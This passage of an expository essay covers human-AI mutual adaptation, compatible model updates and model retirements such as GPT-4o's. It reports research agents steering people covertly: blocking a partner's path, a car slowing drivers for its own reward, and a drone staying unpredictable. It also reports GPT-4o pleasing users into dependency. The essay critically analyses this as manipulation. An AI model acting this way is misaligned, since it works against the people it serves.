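3. If they disagree, it watches whether she switches to its plan or sticks to hers.
4. It updates its estimate of how willing she is to switch.
5. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, taking into account that insisting may waste time.

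The estimate in step 4 concerns the person's *adaptability*, written $\alpha$. This is the probability that she switches to the robot's plan when the two disagree:

$$P(\text{she switches}) = \alpha, \qquad P(\text{she keeps her plan}) = 1-\alpha$$

Someone with $\alpha = 1$ always switches, and someone with $\alpha = 0$ never does. The model also assumes *bounded memory*, meaning the person judges what the robot is doing from only the last $k$ steps.

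In a pilot with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set $k$ to 1. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same moment, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When the person went back to her original plan, the robot inferred that she was adopting its plan, because that had been the robot's plan one step earlier. With $k = 3$, the robot could detect that she was returning to her own plan.

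A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one refusal can change the robot's mind. Suppose a partner is either adaptable, with $\alpha = 0.75$, or stubborn, with $\alpha = 0$, and the robot starts at even odds. An adaptable partner refuses a quarter of the time and a stubborn one always refuses. After one refusal, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{adaptable} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.2$$

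Suppose the better plan earns 20 points, the person's plan earns 15, and each refusal wastes 2 points. If the robot insists once and the person refuses, it can still follow her plan and earn 13.

| | At the start | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is adaptable | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that she switches if the robot insists | 37.5% | 15% |
| Expected points from insisting once more | 15.6 | 14.1 |
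| Points from following her now | 15 | 15 |
| Better choice | Insist | Follow |

The real robot considered five values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 1. If all five start out equally likely, one refusal lowers the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.25.

### What happened with people

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested versions of this robot in three main experiments. In the first, 69 people carried the table online by clicking buttons and watching videos of HERB. In the second, 51 people used a joystick to direct a real robot arm towards one of two bottles (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017, *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*). The third, with 151 people, let the robot speak during the table task (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*).

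| Experiment | What the robot did | People who took the "better" plan | Trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Always insisted | All, since nothing else worked | Lower than for the robot that estimated adaptability |
| Table | Estimated adaptability | 57% | Higher than for the robot that always insisted |
| Table | Learned the person's preference by switching roles | 26% | No higher than for the robot that estimated adaptability |
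| Bottles | Always insisted | All, since the robot ignored the joystick | Lowest |
| Bottles | Estimated adaptability | 12 of 16, in at least one of three trials | 3.9 out of 5 |
| Bottles | Followed the person | 2 of 17 | No clear difference from the robot that estimated adaptability |
| Table with speech | Estimated adaptability without speaking | 60% | Used for comparison |
| Table with speech | Could also say it thought it knew the best way | 79% | Possibly lower |
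| Table with speech | Could also ask the person to rotate the table its way | 100% | About the same |

The robot that estimated adaptability therefore got many people to switch without the loss of trust that came from always insisting. But the first comparison is slightly unfair because role-switching (cross-training) is meant to teach the robot what the person prefers. Unsurprisingly, fewer people gave up their preference with it.

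People whose robot arm always insisted may have trusted it less partly because its behaviour surprised them. The researchers describe telling the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they don't mention warning this group.

In the bottle experiment, each person chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice by making it worth 11 points instead of 10. The higher team score shows that people went along with the robot, but not that they got anything more useful done.

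People also learned about the robot. In a follow-up to the table experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to switch in the first task, 79% refused again in the second. Several explained that they expected HERB to give way because it had done so before. One said that HERB would "eventually figure it out". Only half of those who had switched in the first task switched again in the second.

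The robot's estimate treats adaptability as fixed throughout a task, but giving way can teach people to be stubborn next time. In another follow-up, 43 people did the table task in two rounds. Those who had refused to switch in the first round came to trust the robot more, but only 13% of them switched in the second. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) later modelled how people's expectations of a robot change over time. Their robot can choose between showing what it can do and doing what works best given what the person already knows.

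### Influence that lasts

Other researchers have built agents that steer people without reducing a person's willingness to adapt to a single number. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained *Overcooked* agents on recordings of people playing together. In one kitchen, soups delivered by the human player scored double. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter beside its partner, who then put down an onion and plated the soup.

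Nobody in the recordings had used this trick. The agent combined two separate behaviors from the recordings, putting down a plate and picking up a plate that happened to be nearby. In another kitchen, where tomato soups scored double, it blocked its partner's way to the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes.

Ten people played with these agents, and their teams scored higher than teams with agents that imitated human players. When the researchers replaced the people with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the agents they compared did about equally well. The advantage in that kitchen therefore came from changing what people did.

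Influence can wear off, though. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people share simulated roads with an autonomous car. At each moment, the car's reward was

$$r = -v_H - 10 \times (\text{1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0})$$

where $v_H$ is the speed of the person's car. The car therefore did better when it slowed the person down, while people earned points for making progress. It also assumed that they would respond in the same way every time.

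45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met the car 36 times. The car slowed people at first, but by the end the online participants passed it more often and the drivers in the simulator got further along the road.

Sagheb and colleagues then tried to make the influence last. In one experiment, 11 people walked back and forth across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. One version of the drone earned extra reward for keeping people uncertain about its goals, so it sometimes gave way early and sometimes late. It spent less time backing away from people than a predictable drone did. The statistical test treated more than 300 crossings as independent even though they came from only 11 people, so the result is less certain than it looks.

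In another experiment, 20 people drove alongside a car programmed to account for how its actions would change their later responses. It kept its influence throughout 30 encounters on each of two roads, while the predictable car lost its influence. Adding random noise to the predictable car's movements didn't prevent this. The same group's earlier paper, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues' *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), also found that robots keep their influence better if people can't easily anticipate them.

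This is an odd goal for a robot that shares a space with people, because they need an accurate mental model of the drone to know when it will give way, but this drone performs better if they never form one.

### When leading becomes manipulation

As safeguards, Nikolaidis and colleagues have the robot give way to people who keep refusing, and they check that people still trust it. Giving way protects stubborn people better than easily led ones. In the two-round table experiment, people who trusted the robot and had little confidence in their own ability were more likely to switch plans, though they may have cared about their original plan as much as everyone else did. High trust afterwards isn't a good test either, since someone who has been manipulated may also trust the robot.

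The robot arm has a further safeguard, a penalty for disagreeing with the person. Without the penalty, the robot would always go for the bottle with the higher score, because the joystick can't physically stop it. But the designer, not the person with the joystick, chooses the size of the penalty.

Hong and colleagues compare a well-informed agent to a coach, and warn that an agent with the wrong objective could do harm, as recommender systems do when they waste people's time. They want agents to have "proper uncertainty" about what people value. This would help when an agent misjudges what people value, but not with the autonomous car, which had a clear objective that conflicted with the driver's. Sagheb and colleagues define influence as a change in someone's behaviour that increases the robot's reward, so a robot can succeed by this definition while making that person worse off.

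Under a stricter test, the steering would have to serve the person's own goal, still work if she knew about it, and leave her able to refuse.

| What the robot does | Serves her goal? | Works if she knows? | Can she refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks her to rotate the table its way | Yes, if it is right about the door | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves a plate beside her | Yes, they share a score | Probably | Yes |
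| Blocks her way to the onions | Yes, they share a score | Probably | Not while it is in the way |
| Slows her car | No | Less well, as drivers learned to resist | Yes, at the risk of a crash |
| Hides when the drone will give way | No, it wants to cross first | Less well | Yes, by walking on and trusting it to stop |

By this test, the request about the table is fine and slowing the driver is manipulation. Blocking the onions is harder to judge. It may be a reasonable way to coach someone in a game without speech, but a warehouse worker whose robot silently blocked a shelf could fairly object.

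The speech experiment suggests that a robot can be open without being less effective, because more people switched when the robot asked them to than when it just pushed the table. People were more sceptical when it claimed to know the best way, and some suspected that it was wrong or "programmed to oppose me". Nikolaidis and colleagues then had it make the claim more assertively, without "I think", and 90% of people switched, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Neither version gave the actual reason, which was that the robot's sensor couldn't see the door from the other side. People could check that reason themselves, so a version that gives it would be worth testing.

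### Simulated partners and real ones

*Co-Alignment* tested mutual adaptation using a neural network in place of a person. An AI agent that saw only a small part of a map exchanged short messages with this surrogate, which saw all of it. The pair reached the goal 85.5% of the time when both adapted, compared with 70.3% when only the AI did. But the researchers trained the surrogate together with the AI to do well on the same task. A real person might misunderstand the messages, disagree about the route or get bored.

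The version in which only the AI adapted also lacked a way to learn new messages, a component for matching the partners' internal representations and an instructor to guide the "human". Any of these differences could account for some of the gap. The partner's behaviour in that version was also fixed, so the much lower score on "mutual adaptation" (27% against 90%) is not very informative.

The researchers also tested 15 variants of the system, mostly changing one feature at a time, and these succeeded only 3% to 16% of the time. Raising and lowering the temperature setting both gave about 16%. *Co-Alignment* doesn't explain why all the variants did so much worse than the main system. Until someone explains the gap, the 85.5% figure is weak evidence even about simulated partners.

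Simulations are still useful for finding faults before anyone has to work with a robot, but they are less reliable for ranking designs. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared people's paths in *Overcooked* with those of models trained to imitate them, and found that the models missed some of what people did. A design could look best with such a model because the model leaves out the behaviour that would make the design fail.

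*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) tested co-adaptation with 12 people using a computer mouse whose movements the researchers had altered. The software started with a random mapping from the mouse to the cursor and wasn't told where people wanted to go. It was designed on the assumption that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive, so it searched for mappings that made their commands informative. In under 30 minutes, people could reach their goals faster than with a random mapping. The experiment doesn't show that co-adaptation works better than a good fixed interface, because a random mapping is easy to beat.

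A convincing study of mutual adaptation would need a stronger comparison. One group could work with a robot that adapts to them, a second with the best fixed robot the designers can build, and a third with a robot that replays the changes the adaptive robot made for someone else. The third robot would change as much as the first, but not in response to its current partner. If people did equally well with both, the adaptive robot's response to each person couldn't explain any gain over the fixed robot.

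The researchers should measure something people care about, such as how long it takes to get the table through the door and how often the table hits the frame. They should also follow each pair for weeks, because people may learn to wait until the robot gives in. At the end, they could tell people what the robot had been trying to do and ask whether they would work with it again.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 36 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 57% and 26% in the table experiment, and about 160 per group for a difference half that size.

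## Updating an AI system without breaking what users have learned

When a developer releases a new version of a robot or chatbot, what people have learned about the old one can go out of date. The new version may be better on average but still fail in situations where users had learned to trust the old one.

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The predictions help her decide who should join a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps relying on it for them.

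Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version of the system made 50 mistakes, all on younger patients. She reviewed those patients' cases herself and caught every mistake. The new version makes 20 mistakes, all on elderly patients, and she catches none. The system makes 60% fewer mistakes, but the number of patients who get the wrong decision rises from 0 to 20.

### Measuring compatibility

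A *compatible update* is a new version of a system that still gets right what the old version got right. Few updates achieve this completely, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close they come with a *compatibility score*:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. In the hospital example, the new version gets 930 of the old version's 950 correct cases right, for a score of 0.98. The score is this high even though all 20 new errors are in cases the doctor has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility for a single user, which counts only the cases where that user trusts the system. For the 200 elderly patients alone, the score would be 0.90. This is more informative, but a developer with thousands of users seldom knows when each of them trusts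 the system.

The payoffs from the Marvin game, $0.04 for accepting correct advice and −$0.16 for accepting wrong advice, show how much new errors can cost. A player who trusts exactly the 80% of items that the old version got right earns $0.032 an item. Suppose the new version is 85% accurate, but a tenth of all items are new errors inside the region she trusts. Until she notices, she earns

$$0.70 \times 0.04 - 0.10 \times 0.16 = 0.012$$

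dollars an item, a drop of almost two-thirds. The new version also gets right 15% of items that the old one got wrong, but this doesn't help her because she still does those herself. Each new error costs her $0.20, made up of the $0.04 she used to earn and the $0.16 she now loses.

If she learns the new error boundary perfectly, she will earn $0.034 an item, $0.002 more than before the update. Every item she handles before she adjusts costs her $0.020, so she needs ten items afterwards to make up for each one.

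### The update experiment

Bansal and colleagues had crowdworkers play 150 rounds with an AI system called Marvin, and raised its accuracy from 80% to 85% at round 75. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. For another, it shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For a third group, the new boundary included items that Marvin used to get right. A comparison group got no update.

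Compatible updates to Marvin, the AI, improved players' results. The incompatible update left players worse off than if Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn where it failed. Their results fell after the update, then recovered and levelled off.

The experiment's design made a loss likely, because even a player who knew the new boundary at once would earn only $0.15 more over the remaining 75 rounds, less than the cost of one wrong acceptance. An update that saved more, or that people used for years, could be worth relearning. But the players had an advantage over most users, because they found out immediately whether Marvin was right. The doctor might wait a month to learn that a patient had returned to hospital.

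### Training a more compatible version

Ordinary training does not reliably produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 examples and a replacement on 5,000, then compared the two, averaging over 500 runs. They used both logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a small neural network.

| Prediction | Method | AUC, old to new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
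| Will a convict reoffend? | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Will a convict reoffend? | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower default? | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Will a borrower default? | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

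A score of 0.40 means that the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right, which is surprisingly low for an improved model. If the new version was right at least as often as the old one, the old one was right at most about 62.5% of the time. Above that, the new errors would outnumber the old errors that the update could have fixed. The table's AUC figures don't show whether the new version was right as often, because a model can get better at ranking patients by risk while making more mistakes at the cut-off between "will die" and "will survive". Part of the 0.40 may therefore come from changes in predicted risk near the cut-off.

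The old classifiers were also unusually weak because they were trained on only 200 examples. The experiment shows that a better AUC doesn't guarantee compatibility, but it provides little evidence of how much a typical product update breaks.

Developers can improve compatibility by penalising new errors during training. If $L$ is the ordinary training penalty for a case, the new penalty is

$$L_c = L + \lambda \times L \times (\text{1 if the old version got the case right, otherwise 0})$$

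With $\lambda = 1$, an error on a case that the old version got right counts double, while with $\lambda = 0$, the old version has no effect on training. By trying different values, a developer can see how much accuracy the system loses for each gain in compatibility. In all three domains, the first gains reduced accuracy only slightly, and the losses became more noticeable as the developer pushed compatibility higher. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to match the old one's confidence scores, but this worked less well because those scores were unreliable.

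### Language models

The compatibility score needs a right answer for every case, but a request for a condolence letter has many good answers. Users may also care as much about how a language model replies as about whether it is correct, and both can change when a developer replaces the model.

| What changes | Example | One way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Replies become colder or wordier | Have regular users compare replies without knowing which model wrote them |
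| Refusals | The model declines a request it used to answer | Count refusals on requests it ought to answer |
| Format | It adds a sentence before the data that another program expects | Check that the program can still read the output |
| Tool use | It searches the web instead of reading the attached file | Compare records of which tools each model used |
| Prompts | An instruction that once shortened replies now removes needed detail | Run old prompts unchanged, then try revised ones |

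A developer could calculate a separate compatibility score for each of these. But language models can answer the same request differently each time, so even an unchanged model may not score 1 against itself. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each request acceptably, independently on each attempt, it will score 0.90 against itself, so a new version that scores 0.90 may have broken nothing. The developer should run each request several times on both models and look for requests whose success rate has clearly fallen.

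*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes a full migration at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Its question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly to help call-centre staff during customer conversations. The system ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. Verint says it has to replace a model about once a year, and each retirement affects every product built on that model.

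The team first ruled out models that failed its checks on cost, privacy and regional availability. It then rejected those that couldn't reliably produce the XML format the product needed, including two from OpenAI. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added examples of the format to its prompt. The team then tested correctness, speed and how often each model gave a "don't know" answer. Finally, it checked style, such as whether answers contained phrases like "according to my sources".

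Checking correctness by hand was too slow, so another language model graded the answers. The team compared its grades with human judgments on a sample. On Verint's own questions, the grader accepted 90.5% of the answers that people considered correct, but also 37.5% of those they considered wrong. If $t$ is the first rate, $f$ the second, and $o$ the share of answers the grader accepts, the true share of correct answers is

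$$c = \frac{o-f}{t-f}$$

Without this correction, real differences between models look too small. If one model is right 70% of the time and another 80%, this grader would accept about 74.6% and 79.9% of their answers, shrinking a 10-point difference to 5.3 points. The sample was also small, and the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers could plausibly have been anywhere from 19% to 58%. Casey and colleagues therefore used Bayesian statistics to include this uncertainty in the final comparison.

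Verint rejected three models because it couldn't rule out a drop in correctness, and chose Qwen3-32B for most uses. On the company's own questions, Qwen3-32B's rate of correct answers was an estimated 9.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku's (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2), at a lower price.

The old prompt also transferred better than expected. Casey and colleagues tried manual changes and automatic optimisers on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the model they had chosen for questions about files, but no revised prompt was clearly better overall. One optimiser raised correctness by 8 points on the company's questions, partly by making the model answer "I don't know" more often, but did not help on a public test. Another lowered correctness on the public test by 3.3 points. People who switched image generators in Jahani and colleagues' study sometimes gained from rewriting their prompts, but it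 makes sense to test the old prompt first.

These comparisons are averages, so they can miss the doctor's problem. A new model could get 25 questions right that the old one got wrong, miss 15 that the old one got right, and still answer 10 more correctly overall. Call-centre staff who had learned to rely on those 15 answers would pass mistakes on to customers. Casey and colleagues could have looked for such cases by comparing the two models question by question.

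### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, relayed the concern that losing the model without warning could hurt people who relied on it for life advice. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any later retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

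OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used this feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that these improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

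Fortune (2026) estimated that this 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Counting only daily use also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once a week.

The campaigners were not satisfied with fifteen days' notice. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of failing to give the notice it had promised.

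A warmth setting could not replace what some of these users had lost. Fortune reports that they found GPT-5.2 different partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. OpenAI regarded some of the old behaviour as a fault, and said in a statement quoted by Willison that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". VentureBeat describes one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

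This case is harder than the doctor's because OpenAI and the campaigners disagreed about whether the old behaviour was worth keeping, whereas the doctor and the developer would agree on which predictions were wrong. A compatibility score can't settle that disagreement, because someone has to decide what counts as right before calculating it. The news reports don't settle it either. They show that some people felt the loss strongly, but people who post about a model probably care about it more than most, and the reports can't show how many had become harmfully dependent on it.

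The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, without its training data or methods, so that the company would not have to keep running it.

### What developers promise

OpenAI has since given more notice for some models in ChatGPT, but the periods vary widely.

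| Model | Leaves ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final removal | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 23 December 2026 | About a month |

The Decoder (2026) gives the periods for GPT-4.5 and o3, and Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) gives the date for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users again objected and that some called the replacement inferior. Models are also replaced sooner than they used to be. GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT about half a year after its release (Дорошенко, *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*). Having to switch models on a month's notice is more disruptive if it happens twice a year.

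Developers make firmer promises to businesses that build on their models through an *API*, a connection that lets one program use another.

| Developer | Promise | Old versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice for generally available models, 3 for specialised and image models, and possibly only 2 weeks for previews | Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and an earliest retirement date | Keeps the weights for as long as the company exists |
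| Microsoft | A retirement date set at launch, 18 months ahead | Only existing customers can keep using a model after 12 months |

OpenAI may retire a model sooner than usual for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft can retire one early if it finds a security or compliance fault. The earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* are typically a year after a model's release. A company that adopts a Claude model ten months after release may therefore be sure of only two more months of use. If one team has to move a dozen products, as many as Verint has, 60 days leaves five days for each.

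These promises are only useful if developers keep them. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 text models from its API on 14 January 2027. The models seem to fall under the six-month rule, but OpenAI gave three months' notice and did not explain the difference in its list. A poster on the OpenAI community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

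Six months' notice of a model's retirement can be less useful to developers when the recommended replacement changes during that time. In June 2026, OpenAI told developers that GPT-5 would leave the API in December. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* still recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November the company recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers who had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol then had to decide whether to test again.

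### Why developers don't keep every model

Developers retire old models mainly because of cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models the company offers. Running an old model for a few people ties up chips that could run a new one for many. Each model also needs maintenance and security fixes, and a developer that stopped monitoring an old model might miss new ways of misusing it.

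Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, through the API, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. The company chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it. It has not promised to do the same for other models, but it hopes to make more past models available again eventually, which is possible because it keeps their weights.

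Publishing a retired model's weights would let other people pay to run it, so safety is a stronger reason than cost for refusing. If GPT-4o can encourage delusions, anyone with its weights could offer it without safeguards, and OpenAI could never take it back. A developer that runs a faulty model itself can limit the risk, for example by adding a filter or restricting access, but some faults are too serious for such measures.

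### A procedure for releasing an update

A developer should start by measuring what will change for existing users. For a classifier, this means calculating the compatibility score overall and for each important group of cases, such as elderly patients. For a language model, it means rerunning a sample of real requests, with users' permission, and examining those the new version handles worse. If the new errors occur where people rely on the system most, the developer should try to remove them before release.

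Business customers need fixed versions so that a model doesn't change after they have tested their product with it. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to the same version until OpenAI retires it. ChatGPT users have less control, because when OpenAI retires a model, it automatically moves their conversations and custom chatbots to a newer one, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

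The notice should give the date, the replacement and everything the customer has to change. OpenAI's release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026), did this when the company was about to remove GPT-5.4 from Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI told users to update their default settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Scheduled tasks are easy to forget because people don't watch them run.

Staging the release limits the harm from problems that testing missed. The developer could give the new version to a small random group of users and compare their results with everyone else's. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failed conversations from 5% to 6%, the developer would need about 8,000 conversations with each version, and more if many came from the same people. OpenAI staged its withdrawal of GPT-4o differently, by letting business customers keep it in their custom chatbots until April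 2026.

An explanation should tell people what has got worse as well as what has improved. The most useful message for the doctor would be that she should now check predictions for elderly patients. The developer could show her a few of the new mistakes, as an onboarding lesson would. But Bansal and colleagues point out that people can't keep retraining if updates are frequent, and that some changes are too complicated to summarise. Anthropic has published a pilot support page for people moving between models. It did so after an interview in which Claude Sonnet 3.6, before its retirement, asked for more help for users who valued a particular model.

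Finally, users should be able to return to the old version for a limited time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets organisations keep using some older models while they adapt. The developer can also learn from who switches back. If most of them return to the new version within a few weeks, they probably just needed time to adjust. If they keep switching back for one kind of task, the update may have broken something the tests missed, and the developer should examine that task before removing the old version.

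## Deciding when it is fair to ask people to adapt

When a developer permanently shuts down the old version of a system, its users have to adapt. People accept having to adapt to some products and resent it with others. Few drivers expect car makers to build a car that requires no lessons, but a caller has good reason to object if an automated phone line recognises her neighbours' speech and makes her change her accent.

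### Reasons to ask

Many valuable tools take skill to use. A violin that anyone could play well on the first day would almost certainly do less than a real one, and a photographer who learns a camera's manual settings can take pictures that the automatic mode won't. Skill gives people control over AI systems too. The forum moderator who has learned to brief a model can make it follow her forum's rules on teasing instead of the average forum's. Better design can't completely remove the work of briefing, because only she can decide what the rules should be.

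People are also good at adapting. The students who ordered office supplies from a simulated agent adopted its vocabulary almost immediately. Caleb-Solly, Dogramadzi and colleagues studied older people using an assistive robot called Kompai in a care home, a studio flat and a couple's own home, and discussed designs that would make better use of people's natural ability to adapt. If someone can adapt in a minute to something a developer would need a year to change, waiting for the change may not help her.

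The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes this case more carefully in *Humans and Robots* (2020). He thinks robots and AI should adapt to people by default, but that adapting people to machines can be right if it benefits those people, affects a limited part of their lives, is largely reversible and isn't too invasive. Learning to phrase requests for a chatbot easily meets these conditions. Putting brain implants in warehouse workers so that robots can predict their movements would not, even if it prevented some collisions.

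Nyholm's conditions are sensible, but they work best for one adaptation at a time. Changing how you speak for one phone line is a small demand. Someone who must do it for her bank, her car, her pharmacy and her employer changes how she speaks for much of the day, even though each company asks little of her. The "benefits them" condition also needs care, because the people who benefit may not be the ones who adapt.

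### Reasons not to

Donald Norman argues in *The Design of Everyday Things* that most of what people call human error is bad design. Investigators often stop once they find that someone pressed the wrong button, but they should also ask why that button was so easy to press. If a door needs a sign that says "push", the designer probably chose the wrong handle, and teaching people how to use the door would only hide the mistake. Similarly, a company that answers every complaint about its chatbot with tips on prompting has less reason to improve the chatbot.

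The burden also falls unevenly, and averages can hide this. Suppose one fault in a phone system wastes ten seconds a day for each of a million callers, or almost 2,800 hours in total. Another takes five minutes a day from each of 20,000 callers with a particular accent, or about 1,700 hours. A company that ranks faults by total time lost will start with the ten-second fault, although hardly anyone would notice it and the other causes real frustration.

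When an automated system fails, the blame may fall on the person closest to it, even if that person had only limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made an error, but it was an easy one to make with the information on their instruments.

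Elish finds a similar pattern in how regulators approve aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, as on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the software hasn't malfunctioned by that standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. Yet years of flying with an autopilot may be partly why pilots are out of practice when they have to take over.

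Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents, and she studies public blame rather than legal liability, so it doesn't show how often moral crumple zones occur. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

### Design first, then guards, then training

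A rule from safety engineering settles many of these arguments. ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, tells designers to reduce risk in three steps, in a fixed order.

| Step | Metal press | Car that steers itself on motorways |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by design | Leave a gap too narrow for a hand | Make the steering unavailable on other roads |
| Guard against what remains | Stop the press if someone opens the cover | Track the driver's eyes and slow down if she looks away |
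| Inform and train | Attach warnings and teach the staff | Tell her in the manual to keep watching the road |

Narrowing the gap comes before training because a narrow gap protects even workers who are tired, new, or have never read the manual, while training protects only people who received it and still remember it.

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act applies the same order to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks they can't eliminate, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This duty doesn't apply yet because the 2026 amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains it, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems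 and from 2 August 2028 to those that act as safety components in regulated products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The weaker duty on AI literacy in Article 4 already applies, so for at least another year organisations will have a duty under the Act to support training, while providers won't yet have to reduce risks through design.

American product-liability law has a similar principle. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product unsafe. A warning doesn't excuse the maker if a safer design was reasonably available. States differ in how closely they follow the *Restatement*, and some instead consider what an ordinary consumer would expect.

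The order reaches its limits sooner with AI than with a metal press. A designer can't remove a hazard that is part of what makes the product useful. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject will get some of them wrong, and restricting it to subjects where it never errs would leave very little. Guards can create new problems, as when an autopilot protects pilots from mistakes and they lose practice. The word "reasonable" leaves open how much a maker must spend. And an engineer looking for injuries may never list the effort of changing one's accent as a hazard, although the EU's rules also cover risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination.

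### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to adapt to software it had barely told them about. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, the software, called MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

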